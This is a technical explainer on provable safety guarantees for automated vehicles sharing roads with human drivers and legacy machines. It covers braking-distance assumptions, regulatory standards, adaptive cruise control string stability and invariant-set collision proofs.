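# Safety guarantees for AI agents among human and legacy-software neighbours

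## What does a safety guarantee say when the neighbours are outside one's control?

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a certain harm will not happen as long as listed assumptions hold. Engineers have long relied on such statements for machines that work behind a fence, where the builder controls nearly everything the assumptions mention. But automated cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and software agents on a shared network work among people and older machines, and whether anyone comes to harm depends partly on how those neighbours behave. In this section, "the agent" means the automated system that someone wants to certify. Its makers can inspect it, rewrite it and prove theorems about it, but they cannot do any of this for neighbours such as the driver in the next lane.

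A guarantee for such an agent is therefore conditional. If the neighbours' behaviour stays within a set A, then property P holds. For example, A might include all driving in which no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and P might be that two cars never touch. A proof can show that P follows from A, but not that the actual neighbours will stay within A. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) make a similar distinction in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They use verification to show that a model contains no bugs, and monitors running on the robot to check whether the model is realistic.

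### One car behind another

The dependence on A is easiest to see with two cars in a single lane. The gap $s$ is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The follower drives at speed $v$ and the leader at speed $v_l$. The follower's acceleration $a$, negative when it brakes, is the only one of these quantities that the follower chooses directly. The rest is bookkeeping:

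$$\frac{ds}{dt} = v_l - v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a.$$

A controller is the rule that turns measurements into a choice of $a$. In an automated car it is a program; in a human driver it is habit and reflex. Neither acts at once, so the acceleration at time $t$ depends on what the gap and speeds were a reaction delay $\tau$ earlier:

$$a(t) = f\big(s(t-\tau),\, v(t-\tau),\, v_l(t-\tau)\big).$$

Drivers and regulators often express the gap as a time headway, $s/v$, the number of seconds the follower needs to cover the gap at its present speed. The two-second rule taught in driving schools is a time headway. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, also uses one, setting the minimum following distance as the car's own speed multiplied by a minimum time gap.

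If both cars hold the same speed, the gap $s$ stays constant. A disturbance is any departure from that steady state, such as the leader slowing from 20 to 18 m/s for a few seconds because a lorry pulls out. String stability concerns whether disturbances grow as they pass down a long line of cars. For a single follower, the main question is whether $s$ ever reaches zero.

The neighbour enters this model only through $v_l(t)$, which the follower can measure but not choose. So A is a set of possible speed histories for the leader, and P is the statement that $s(t) > 0$ at all times. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 4 m/s² for comfortable braking by the car behind and 8 m/s² for emergency braking by the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 35 metres apart (a time headway of 1.75 seconds).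 When the leader brakes, the follower holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. It covers 6 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking.

A leader that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 25 metres, and the two cars come to rest 4 metres apart. A leader with better tyres that brakes at 10 m/s² stops after 20 metres, and the follower runs into it at about 10 km/h. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the follower hits it at about 47 km/h. The same controller is safe behind any leader that brakes at up to roughly 9.5 m/s², but unsafe if the set of possible leaders includes one that brakes harder. A real following car could brake harder than 4 m/s² in an emergency, which would raise the threshold but not remove it.

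One could enlarge A until it contains every leader, including the one that stops dead. The follower then needs a gap of more than 56 metres, compared with 31 metres behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s². The difference is a safety margin to cover what the neighbour might do, and it reduces how much traffic the road can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 72 km/h carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,200 at the longer one. *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* (2018) warns that when automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, a provably safe system may carry less traffic than human drivers manage by themselves.

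### Who draws the line around A

The follower cannot know how well the brakes of the car ahead work. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that regulators should set the braking figures that a follower relies on, since these define what one driver may assume about another. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, partly does this by listing the minimum assumptions that a car's safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) quotes the test for that phrase, which is that the behaviour must be "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". However, the standard covers only motion, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*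 (2024) notes that it leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

European law already has the conditional form. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes with full force, "provided that there was no cut-in by another vehicle". If another vehicle does cut in, and the two are closing at 60 km/h with more than 1.64 seconds left before impact, the automated car must avoid the collision. The figure is 3.63 seconds for a vehicle with standing passengers, whose assumed maximum braking is only 2.4 m/s². The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A driver who cuts in later than these limits allow is outside A, and the duty to avoid the collision lapses. Even then, the car may switch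 to softening the impact only if its manufacturer can show that this is safer.

A guarantee can be stronger when it covers a narrower setting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) drops those conditions for automated valet parking, where the car drives at 30 km/h at most, and requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path in the direction of driving. With the braking figures of the 2022 regulation, a car at 30 km/h still needs about eight metres to stop, and a child can step out closer than that, so the guarantee still depends on conditions. These are now in the manufacturer's specification, which sets the safety distance, the maximum speed and the smallest road user that the system must detect.

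### What the agent promises and what it leaves to others

A worst-case guarantee, such as the one in the two-car example, holds for every behaviour inside A, however unlikely. If the neighbours behave in a way that is outside A, it guarantees nothing, not even a lower chance of a crash. The set A also cannot contain every possible behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle can do nothing to prevent the crash, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep the car in the parking lot.

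A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. Demonstrating that through driving alone would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles. Even a million hours without a death would not distinguish a perfect system from one as deadly as a human driver, because the deadly system would have a better than one-in-three chance of the same record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that the count must restart after a change to the planning software.

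This kind of promise also depends, less visibly, on the neighbours continuing to behave as they did while the engineers collected the data. Their behaviour may change, sometimes because of the agent itself. For example, once in a hundred million hours, a new driving program might make an odd manoeuvre that confuses the humans nearby, and no earlier recording would contain their reaction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the car-technology company Mobileye, proposed guaranteeing instead that the agent will never be part of the cause of an accident. They call the scheme responsibility-sensitive safety and model it on the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must make allowance for reasonable mistakes by others. This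 is still a worst-case guarantee in form, but A now contains what a responsible road user might do rather than everything a vehicle physically could do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the reasoning and says that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible.

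An agent could keep this promise perfectly and still be in many crashes that were somebody else's fault, and the people in the car would be hurt just as badly. The promise's value therefore depends on how much blame its definition of fault assigns to the agent. Mitsch and colleagues worked out this dependence for ground robots, with a machine-checked proof for each of four promises.

| Promise | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about obstacles |
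|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving | They stay below a known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | As passive safety, and it stops only where others still have room to stop | A known top speed, a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It touches nothing while moving, except an obstacle it could not see, and then only if it stayed within the area it could observe | They stay below a known top speed |

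Passive safety requires very few assumptions, but a robot can satisfy it by stopping abruptly in front of a vehicle that has no time left to brake. The friendly version forbids this, so the robot's designers must assume more about how fast others react and how hard they can brake. The European rules for merging into traffic make the same trade-off. The automated car must leave approaching vehicles enough time, on the assumption that their drivers react within 1.5 seconds and need not brake harder than 3 m/s².

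Regulators have not settled on one kind of guarantee. An older UN rule forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" but does not quantify those terms, as *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) observes. The draft of the new global regulation on automated driving used a causal standard. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it required that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and set no numerical performance requirements. UN News (2026), reporting the adoption of the rules in June, also described a comparative standard, under which the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

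### Neighbours who never agreed to anything

Designers who control both sides of an interaction can write an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption is true. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) builds the safety of a whole traffic system from such contracts. In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applies them to road vehicles, whatever one vehicle guarantees must fall within what every other vehicle assumes, or nobody can guarantee correct behaviour. People near an automated car also have expectations of it, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes monitoring what they may reasonably expect, as a complement to IEEE 2846.

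A legacy actor is a neighbour with no such contract. Nobody built it to the agent's specification, the agent's makers cannot update it, and it may behave in undocumented ways. Examples include a driver who looks at a phone and brakes a second late, a twenty-year-old lorry whose worn brakes give it a stopping distance that nobody around it knows, and an old payment server that sometimes carries out a request and then reports that it failed.

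The term "legacy" comes from traffic research. *Priority-based coordination of autonomous and legacy vehicles at intersection* (2014) uses it for cars that lack the new communication devices, so their drivers do not know the order in which the automated cars have agreed to cross. The paper assumes that every human driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and never runs into it, but rear-end collisions show that this is not always true. Hasuo faces the same difficulty in a logic-based approach. He treats the rules of responsible driving as contracts that all participants must respect, and acknowledges that human drivers may break them, in which case the rules can still be used to establish who was at fault.

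So the agent's designers write both halves of a contract the other party has never seen, and they have to infer from outside what belongs in A. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated car has no access to the intentions of the people around it and must guess at them from movement, context and traffic rules. The standard formulas for human car-following, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, reproduce the broad patterns of traffic fairly well but miss much of the variation between individual drivers, which a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

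### Why road traffic is the main case

Researchers have treated these difficulties most exactly in road traffic, where a gap, two speeds and an acceleration are enough for a usable model. They have proved theorems about this model and had computers check them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following the responsibility-sensitive rule does not collide with the car ahead. It then compiled the verified model into code for simulation, with monitors to measure how well the model and simulation agree. Engineers can also test the model's predictions with instrumented cars on a test track or an open motorway.

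Tyres and road surface also limit how hard any car can brake, so even an unknown driver's behaviour falls inside some set A, unless the car crashes. Nothing comparable limits what an old server may send back, and it is much less clear what should replace gap and speed for software agents built on language models.

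## Why does a small disturbance grow along a line of vehicles?

In a line of more than two cars, each follower also leads the car behind it, and it may pass on a disturbance larger or smaller than the one it received. A car's gain is the size of the disturbance after passing that car divided by its size before. If one car slows by 1 m/s for a few seconds and its follower slows by 1.1 m/s, the follower's gain is 1.1. Gains multiply along the line, so after twenty such followers the slowdown has grown from 1 m/s to 6.7 m/s, even though each follower slows only 10% more than the car ahead.

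A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from each vehicle to the next, which means every vehicle's gain is at most 1. A weaker property, head-to-tail string stability, requires only that the disturbance is no larger at the last vehicle than at the first, so some vehicles may amplify it if others damp it enough.

For small disturbances, a car's gain depends on its own controller and not on who is driving ahead. The makers of an automated car can therefore promise a gain of at most 1 without knowing anything about the neighbours' brakes.

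### The gain of a standard cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap and the speed of the car ahead, usually by radar, and works the throttle and brakes to follow it. Manufacturers keep their control programs secret, but researchers commonly model them with one linear rule, which Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, analyse in detail:

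$$a = k_p\,(s - r - h v) + k_v\,(v_l - v).$$

The car aims for a gap of $r + hv$, where $r$ is the gap at standstill and $h$ is the target time headway. The constant $k_p$ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and $k_v$ how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. If both are positive, a single follower behind a steady leader always settles at its target gap. A controller can therefore pass a test of whether one car settles and still amplify every slow disturbance.

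To find the gain, differentiate the rule once with respect to time. The gap changes at the rate $v_l - v$, so it drops out and only speeds remain:

$$\ddot v = k_p\,(v_l - v - h\dot v) + k_v\,(\dot v_l - \dot v).$$

Engineers solve such equations with the Laplace transform, which turns each time derivative into multiplication by a variable, written $z$ below because $s$ already stands for the gap. Collecting terms gives the ratio of the follower's speed deviation to the leader's:

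$$G(z) = \frac{k_v z + k_p}{z^2 + (k_p h + k_v)\,z + k_p}.$$

Suppose the leader's speed ripples gently around its average, $\omega$ radians per second. The follower's speed then ripples at the same frequency, and its ripple is $|G(i\omega)|$ times as large, where

$$|G(i\omega)|^2 = \frac{k_v^2\omega^2 + k_p^2}{(k_p-\omega^2)^2 + (k_p h + k_v)^2\omega^2}.$$

This is at most 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. Subtracting one from the other leaves

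$$\omega^2\left[\omega^2 + k_p\left(h^2k_p + 2hk_v - 2\right)\right] \ge 0.$$

For fast ripples the $\omega^2$ inside the bracket dominates and the inequality always holds. For very slow ripples that term vanishes, so the inequality can hold at every frequency only if

$$h^2 k_p + 2 h k_v \ge 2.$$

A controller that does not meet this condition amplifies every ripple with a frequency below $\sqrt{k_p(2 - h^2k_p - 2hk_v)}$ radians per second and damps all faster ones. The growing waves are therefore long and gentle at first, and a passenger in one of the front cars might not notice them.

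### A line of cars with a one-second headway

Suppose $h = 1$ s, $k_p = 0.5$ per second squared and $k_v = 0.25$ per second. The left-hand side of the condition is then 1, half of what is required, and ripples with a period longer than about 9 seconds grow. The ripple that grows most has a frequency of 0.49 rad/s, or one cycle every 13 seconds, and a gain of 1.14 per car. At that frequency, a ripple of 1 m/s becomes 3.8 m/s after ten cars. In a line travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives a swing larger than 20 m/s by the 23rd car, which would require negative speeds. The linear formula no longer applies by then, and the drivers at the back are in stop-and-go traffic. A ripple with a period of 5 seconds shrinks to about 40% of its size at the first follower.

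One way to stop the disturbance from growing is to lengthen the headway. With the same two constants, the line becomes string stable at $h = 1.56$ s, but the lane carries fewer vehicles. With 5-metre cars and a standstill gap of 2 metres, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 2,700 vehicles an hour at the one-second headway and about 1,900 at the longer one. Another way is to keep the one-second headway and triple $k_v$ to 0.75, so the car reacts more sharply to every change of speed ahead. Passengers may dislike this, and it only works if the sensors and brakes respond quickly.

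In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) simulated nine such followers with both constants set to 0.5. At an effective headway of 0.75 s, the cars overshot when the leader slowed and when it sped up. At 3.2 s, each car responded more smoothly than the one in front. The threshold headway for those constants is about 1.24 s.

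### Energy and peak

The condition above limits a disturbance's energy, which in this field means the squared speed deviation added up over time. The square root of this energy is the L2 norm, and the largest gain over all frequencies is exactly the largest factor by which a follower can increase that norm. But whether a car further back has to stop depends on the disturbance's depth, which is its largest speed deviation, or L-infinity norm. A dip of 1 m/s lasting 8 seconds has the same energy as a dip of 2 m/s lasting 2 seconds, but the second is twice as deep.

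Theodosis and colleagues give a separate condition for the peak:

$$(h k_p + k_v)^2 \ge 4 k_p.$$

This condition ensures that the follower's speed does not oscillate as it settles to a new steady value. A controller with $h = 1$, $k_p = 2$ and $k_v = 0.1$ meets the energy condition (2.2 against a required 2) but not this one (4.4 against a required 8). If the leader drops from 20 to 15 m/s and stays there, the follower briefly falls to about 14.85 m/s. Its largest drop in speed is about 3% greater than the leader's, even though no ripple of any frequency grows.

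The peak condition is not quite enough on its own either. With $h = 1/3$ s, $k_p = 1.5$ and $k_v = 2$ it holds, at 6.25 against 6, but the energy condition fails and the worst steady ripple still grows by about 2% per car. A simpler and stricter requirement avoids the difficulty:

$$h k_v \ge 1.$$

Theodosis and colleagues show that this condition implies the other two, and it also helps prevent collisions. It matches what *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) calls overdamped string stability, in which disturbances die away along the line without oscillating. In the one-second example, it would require a $k_v$ of at least 1, four times the original value.

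All of these conditions apply to the linear rule, which allows unlimited speeds and accelerations. Theodosis and colleagues also designed a nonlinear version that keeps speeds within a limit and moderates accelerations, and they proved its string stability without using a linear approximation. The cars in their line may have different headways and constants.

### Why keeping a constant distance fails

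This controller cannot keep disturbances from growing along a line of cars that all keep a fixed distance, say 10 metres, at any speed, although such a line would use the road very efficiently. A fixed distance means $h = 0$, which turns the energy condition into $0 \ge 2$, so no choice of constants can satisfy it. With the constants of the earlier example, each follower would triple the size of a ripple at 0.71 rad/s.

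The reason applies to other controllers too. Suppose the leader slows from 20 to 18 m/s and stays there. The follower reacts slightly late, so for a moment it drives faster than the leader and the gap shrinks. To restore the original distance, it must then drive slower than 18 m/s for a while. It therefore slows down more than its leader did, and the next car will have to slow down even more. By contrast, a follower that keeps a headway of 1 second needs a gap 2 metres shorter at the lower speed, so it can lose 2 metres while it reacts and doesn't have to regain them.

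According to Korbmacher and colleagues, pioneering studies had ruled out constant spacing by the mid-1990s, among them work by Swaroop, Hedrick and others. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, extended the result to every linear controller that relies only on the distance to the car ahead. Their argument rests on a kind of conservation law. For the standard controller it takes the form

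$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\ln|G(i\omega)|}{\omega^2}\,d\omega = -\frac{\pi h}{2}.$$

The logarithm is positive at frequencies where the car amplifies a disturbance and negative where it damps one. With zero headway ($h = 0$), the positive and negative contributions must cancel exactly. Every real car damps very fast disturbances because it cannot change speed instantly, so it must amplify some slower ones. Retuning the controller only moves the amplification to other frequencies. A positive headway makes the total negative, which makes it possible to design a controller that never amplifies, though a badly tuned controller will still amplify some disturbances.

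Communication between vehicles can also keep a disturbance from growing. If the car ahead broadcasts its acceleration by radio, the follower can start braking at almost the same moment, before the gap has shrunk. Engineers call this cooperative adaptive cruise control. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which it cut the time gap from the usual 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6. They also describe a 2014 test by Milanés and Shladover in which four cars were string unstable under ordinary ACC but string stable once they communicated. Disturbances can still grow if the cars follow too closely. In simulations of one cooperative controller, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that they grew at a headway of 0.2 seconds but not above about 0.4.

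A legacy car broadcasts nothing, however, so an automated car behind it must rely on its own sensors and needs the longer headway. One compromise is the controller in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2024), which keeps a short time gap in steady traffic and lengthens it while a disturbance passes.

### What commercial systems do

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car drove a set speed profile, and the test car followed that car using ACC at its shortest or longest distance setting. In some runs the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others it slowed by as much as 20 mph for 5 seconds, or sped up in steps to 75 mph. Satellite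 receivers recorded the speed and position of both cars.

The control programs were secret, so the researchers modelled each car with the standard rule, adding a delay $\tau$ before the car registers the gap and the leader's speed. They searched for the values of $k_p$, $k_v$, $h$, $r$ and $\tau$ that best reproduced the car's recorded speed. The fitted models of all seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

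They were not close to the line. The preprint of the study, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues' *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), lists fitted values for all fourteen combinations of car and setting. Put into the energy condition, they give between 0.30 and 0.89 where string stability requires 2, and that ignores the delay. With the delay included, slow ripples grow unless

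$$h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge 2 + 2\tau\,(hk_p + k_v).$$

No choice of constants can satisfy this condition if the delay is at least as long as the headway. Two of the cars had a delay that long at their shortest setting. One was vehicle A, a full-size sedan with a headway of 0.82 seconds and a delay of 0.95 seconds.

The researchers tested the prediction with seven real, identical sedans of that model, all at the shortest setting, driving in a line behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the drop in speed grew from 6 mph for the leader to 25 mph for the last car, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car fell below 25 mph, its ACC's minimum operating speed, and the system returned control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so if anything it underestimated the problem.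 In simulated lines of four other car models at the shortest setting, the seventh or eighth car hit the one ahead. Gunter and colleagues caution that these simulations left out the emergency braking systems that real cars have.

A second body of evidence comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which built an open database of car-following tests, described by Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) in *openACC*. Its first version covers 11 cars with commercial ACC in three campaigns in 2018 and 2019, two on Italian motorways and one on a Swedish test track. In ordinary driving, the systems took roughly 1.6 to 2.7 seconds to respond to a change ahead. On the test track, the four cars studied kept typical headways of 1.2 to 1.3 seconds at their shortest setting. The lines were string unstable, especially at short headways. Makridis and colleagues also point out that manufacturers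 do not have to provide any evidence of how ACC performs, because they sell it as a comfort feature for which the driver remains responsible.

The American finding may depend on the fitted model. El-Baklish and colleagues instead estimated each car's largest gain directly from openACC speed recordings, though they still assumed that the cars respond linearly. They also found that commercial ACC is string unstable, and the gain was consistently lower at the longest distance setting.

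Whether human drivers do better is less clear. In the same analysis, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were below 1. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a line of 25 human-driven cars absorbed small fluctuations, while a simulated line using the fitted American model turned them into six bands of slow traffic. But the human run averaged 39 km/h, and the slowest speed set for the leader in the tests used to fit the model was about 56 km/h, so the comparison applies the model well outside the range of its data. Other experiments, which Korbmacher and colleagues review, found that human drivers also amplify disturbances and can create a jam on a circular track with no obstacle.

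Newer cars may differ. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial ACC systems are not string stable, and blamed slow responses that manufacturers accept for comfort, but the tests they review used cars from around 2019 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues write that they had to simulate their automated line because no large dataset of ACC lines in everyday traffic exists. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. In 326 leader-follower pairs from openACC, electric cars under ACC had smoother speeds than combustion cars and over 85% fewer critical safety events, perhaps because electric motors and regenerative braking respond faster. But smoother driving does not by itself put the gain below 1, and the 2015 electric car that Gunter, Janssen and colleagues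 tested was string unstable. String instability under ACC is well established for cars of the late 2010s and is a reasonable presumption for models sold since 2024, though it should be tested in them.

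## Does damping disturbances also prevent collisions?

A line of string-stable cars can still crash. String stability describes how a disturbance at one car compares with the same disturbance at the next, while a collision depends on the gap when braking begins, each car's speed and how hard each car can brake. None of these quantities appears in the energy condition $h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge 2$. The standstill gap $r$ doesn't appear either, so cars that stop 2 metres apart have the same gain as cars that stop 20 centimetres apart. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) therefore treats string stability and freedom from collisions as separate properties.

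For the standard constant-headway controller, however, a simple condition that rules out collisions when the brakes are strong enough also stops disturbances from growing.

### A set of states that the cars never leave

An invariant set is a set of states that a system, once inside, never leaves. If no state in the set is a collision, a line of cars that starts inside it will never have one. Theodosis and colleagues found such a set for the linear controller. It contains every state in which no car is reversing and each car's gap satisfies

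$$s \ge r + c\,v,$$

where the constant $c$, in seconds, acts as a minimum headway. One way to prove that the cars stay inside is to look only at the edges of the set. Write $Q = s - r - cv$ for the gap a car has to spare. Under the controller, speed and spare gap change at the rates

$$\dot v = k_v v_l + k_p Q - \big(k_v + k_p(h-c)\big)v,$$

$$\dot Q = (1 - ck_v)\,v_l + \big(ck_v - 1 + ck_p(h-c)\big)v - ck_pQ.$$

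A car can leave the set only through $v = 0$ or $Q = 0$. When $v = 0$, the first equation leaves $k_v v_l + k_p Q$, which is never negative, so the car cannot start to reverse. When $Q = 0$, the spare gap cannot shrink as long as both brackets in the second equation are at least zero:

$$1 - ck_v \ge 0, \qquad ck_v - 1 + ck_p(h-c) \ge 0.$$

The theorem's remaining condition, $hk_v \ge 1$, ensures that a suitable $c$ exists, because $c = 1/k_v$ then satisfies both requirements. The argument assumes nothing about the car ahead except that it does not reverse. It therefore holds however suddenly the front car brakes, and it applies to each pair of cars down the line because the followers never reverse either.

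The size of the set depends on the tuning. With $h = 1$ s, $k_p = 0.5$ and $k_v = 1$, the only possible $c$ is 1 second. A car at 20 m/s with a 2-metre standstill gap must then start at least 22 metres behind the car ahead, which is its normal following distance. Raising $k_p$ to 2 allows $c = 0.5$ seconds, so 12 metres is enough.

The link to string stability takes two lines of algebra. If $hk_v \ge 1$, then $h^2k_p + 2hk_v$ is greater than 2, which is the energy condition. The peak condition follows because a sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product:

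$$hk_p + k_v \ge 2\sqrt{hk_pk_v} \ge 2\sqrt{k_p}.$$

Once the effect of the starting state has died away, the follower's speed is a weighted sum of the leader's past speeds, with weights that add up to 1. If a leader that never reverses can never make the follower reverse, none of those weights can be negative. The follower's speed is then an average of the leader's past speeds, so it cannot vary more widely than they do.

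### A controller that passes one test and fails two

The converse is false. Theodosis and colleagues' counterexample is the controller with $h = 1$, $k_p = 2$ and $k_v = 0.1$, which overshot when its leader slowed from 20 to 15 m/s. It fails the safety condition as well as the peak condition.

| Condition | Value | Required | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: $h^2k_p + 2hk_v$ | 2.2 | at least 2 | Yes |
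| Peak: $(hk_p + k_v)^2$ | 4.41 | at least 8 | No |
| Safety: $hk_v$ | 0.1 | at least 1 | No |

Suppose a car with this controller is following at 20 m/s, at its normal distance, when the car ahead stops almost on the spot. Even with unlimited brakes, the follower overshoots its standstill gap by 0.98 metres and then has to back up. It stops in time if the standstill gap is 2 metres, but hits the car ahead if the gap is 0.9 metres. Raising $k_v$ to 1 removes the overshoot. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that fails $hk_v \ge 1$ may still be safe.

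Cars with well-tuned controllers can still collide if they start too close together. *Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou, 2020) simulates five followers with $h = 1$, $k_p = 0.2$ and $k_v = 1$, which satisfies $hk_v \ge 1$. The followers began at 30 m/s, with the first 20 metres behind a leader travelling at 10 m/s and the others 10 metres apart. The leader then slowed to 1 m/s, and the second follower hit the first. Given the large standstill gap in that simulation, starting inside the invariant set would have required 58 metres between cars.

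Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, charted string stability and safety together for an automated car behind a human driver. They used a stricter definition of safety, under which the automated car must always keep a gap of at least 1 metre plus a headway of $h = 1.67$ seconds. For one choice of gap correction ($k_p = 0.24$) and speeds up to 15 m/s, the car is string stable whenever $k_v$, which sets how strongly it matches the leader's speed, is at least 0.4. It is provably safe only if $k_v$ lies between about 0.54 and 0.66. Above that range, the car can speed up too much when the leader pulls away, which reduces its headway. As the top speed rises, the safe range narrows to the single value $k_v = 1/h$.

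Molnar and colleagues also offer a way around such a narrow range. Designers can tune the controller for smooth traffic and add a safety filter, which calculates the highest acceleration that keeps the car in the safe set and overrides the controller whenever the controller would exceed it. In their simulation of an emergency stop, the filter made an unsafe tuning safe. But their proofs, like the invariant-set theorem, assume the car can brake as hard as the formula requires.

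### What finite brakes do to the proof

A car using the provably safe controller with $h = 1$, $k_p = 0.5$ and $k_v = 1$ follows a leader at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, the follower never has to brake harder than 7.3 m/s², which good tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the leader instead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the controller commands braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. A car limited to 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the wreck at about 25 km/h. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption about the brakes is false for this car. Theodosis and colleagues' nonlinear controller does limit acceleration, but with the settings in their first simulation (a headway of 0.8 seconds and a top speed of 20 m/s), that limit is above 25 m/s².

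Unequal brakes can also cause a crash. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020) simulated emergency stops in which each car's maximum braking was drawn at random from a passenger-car distribution. The headway was long enough for string stability if all the cars had been identical, but a car with worn brakes could still hit a car ahead with better brakes.

Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, built the limits into the proof. They express each vehicle's braking limit as a fraction of its weight and write $c_d$ for the smallest such fraction in the line. Against it they set $\varpi$, the largest share of that braking that a downhill slope and other disturbances, such as modelling errors, could cancel. The deceleration that every vehicle can guarantee is then

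$$\delta = g\,(c_d - \varpi),$$

which must be positive. On ice, where a car may manage a braking force of only a tenth of its weight, a 12% downhill slope is enough to violate this condition. In their first simulation $c_d$ is 0.8 and $\varpi$ about 0.024, which gives a guaranteed 7.6 m/s².

The controller then adds a relative braking distance to the usual headway:

$$d_b = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{v^2 - v_l^2}{2\delta}\right\}.$$

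This is the extra distance the follower would need to stop if both vehicles braked at $\delta$. It is zero when the follower is no faster than the vehicle ahead, so it adds no distance in steady traffic. The controller uses a smoothed version of this formula. With $\delta$ = 7.6 m/s², a car doing 20 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s would keep an extra 20 metres. The controller holds each vehicle's spacing within a narrow band around the resulting target. If a vehicle's engine is too weak to keep up, the band widens to let it fall further behind, but never to let it get closer.

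Under these and further conditions, Trakas and colleagues proved that no vehicle hits the one ahead or exceeds its brake and engine limits. They also proved a weaker form of string stability. Each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds that its predecessor has already driven (widened, if necessary, to include the follower's own starting speed), plus or minus an offset of at most

$$\Theta = \frac{W + v_{\max}^2/(2\delta)}{\lambda},$$

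where $W$ is a bound on the width of the band, $v_{\max}$ the speed limit built into the controller and $\lambda$ its basic time headway. With the values from the first simulation and a band about 0.6 metres wide, the offset is about 1.4 m/s. A ripple of 0.1 m/s could therefore grow more than tenfold at a single vehicle without violating the bound. The offsets also add up along the line, and after ten vehicles they come to more than the 10 m/s speed limit. The bound is tighter for slowdowns, where the same band allows only about 0.12 m/s per vehicle.

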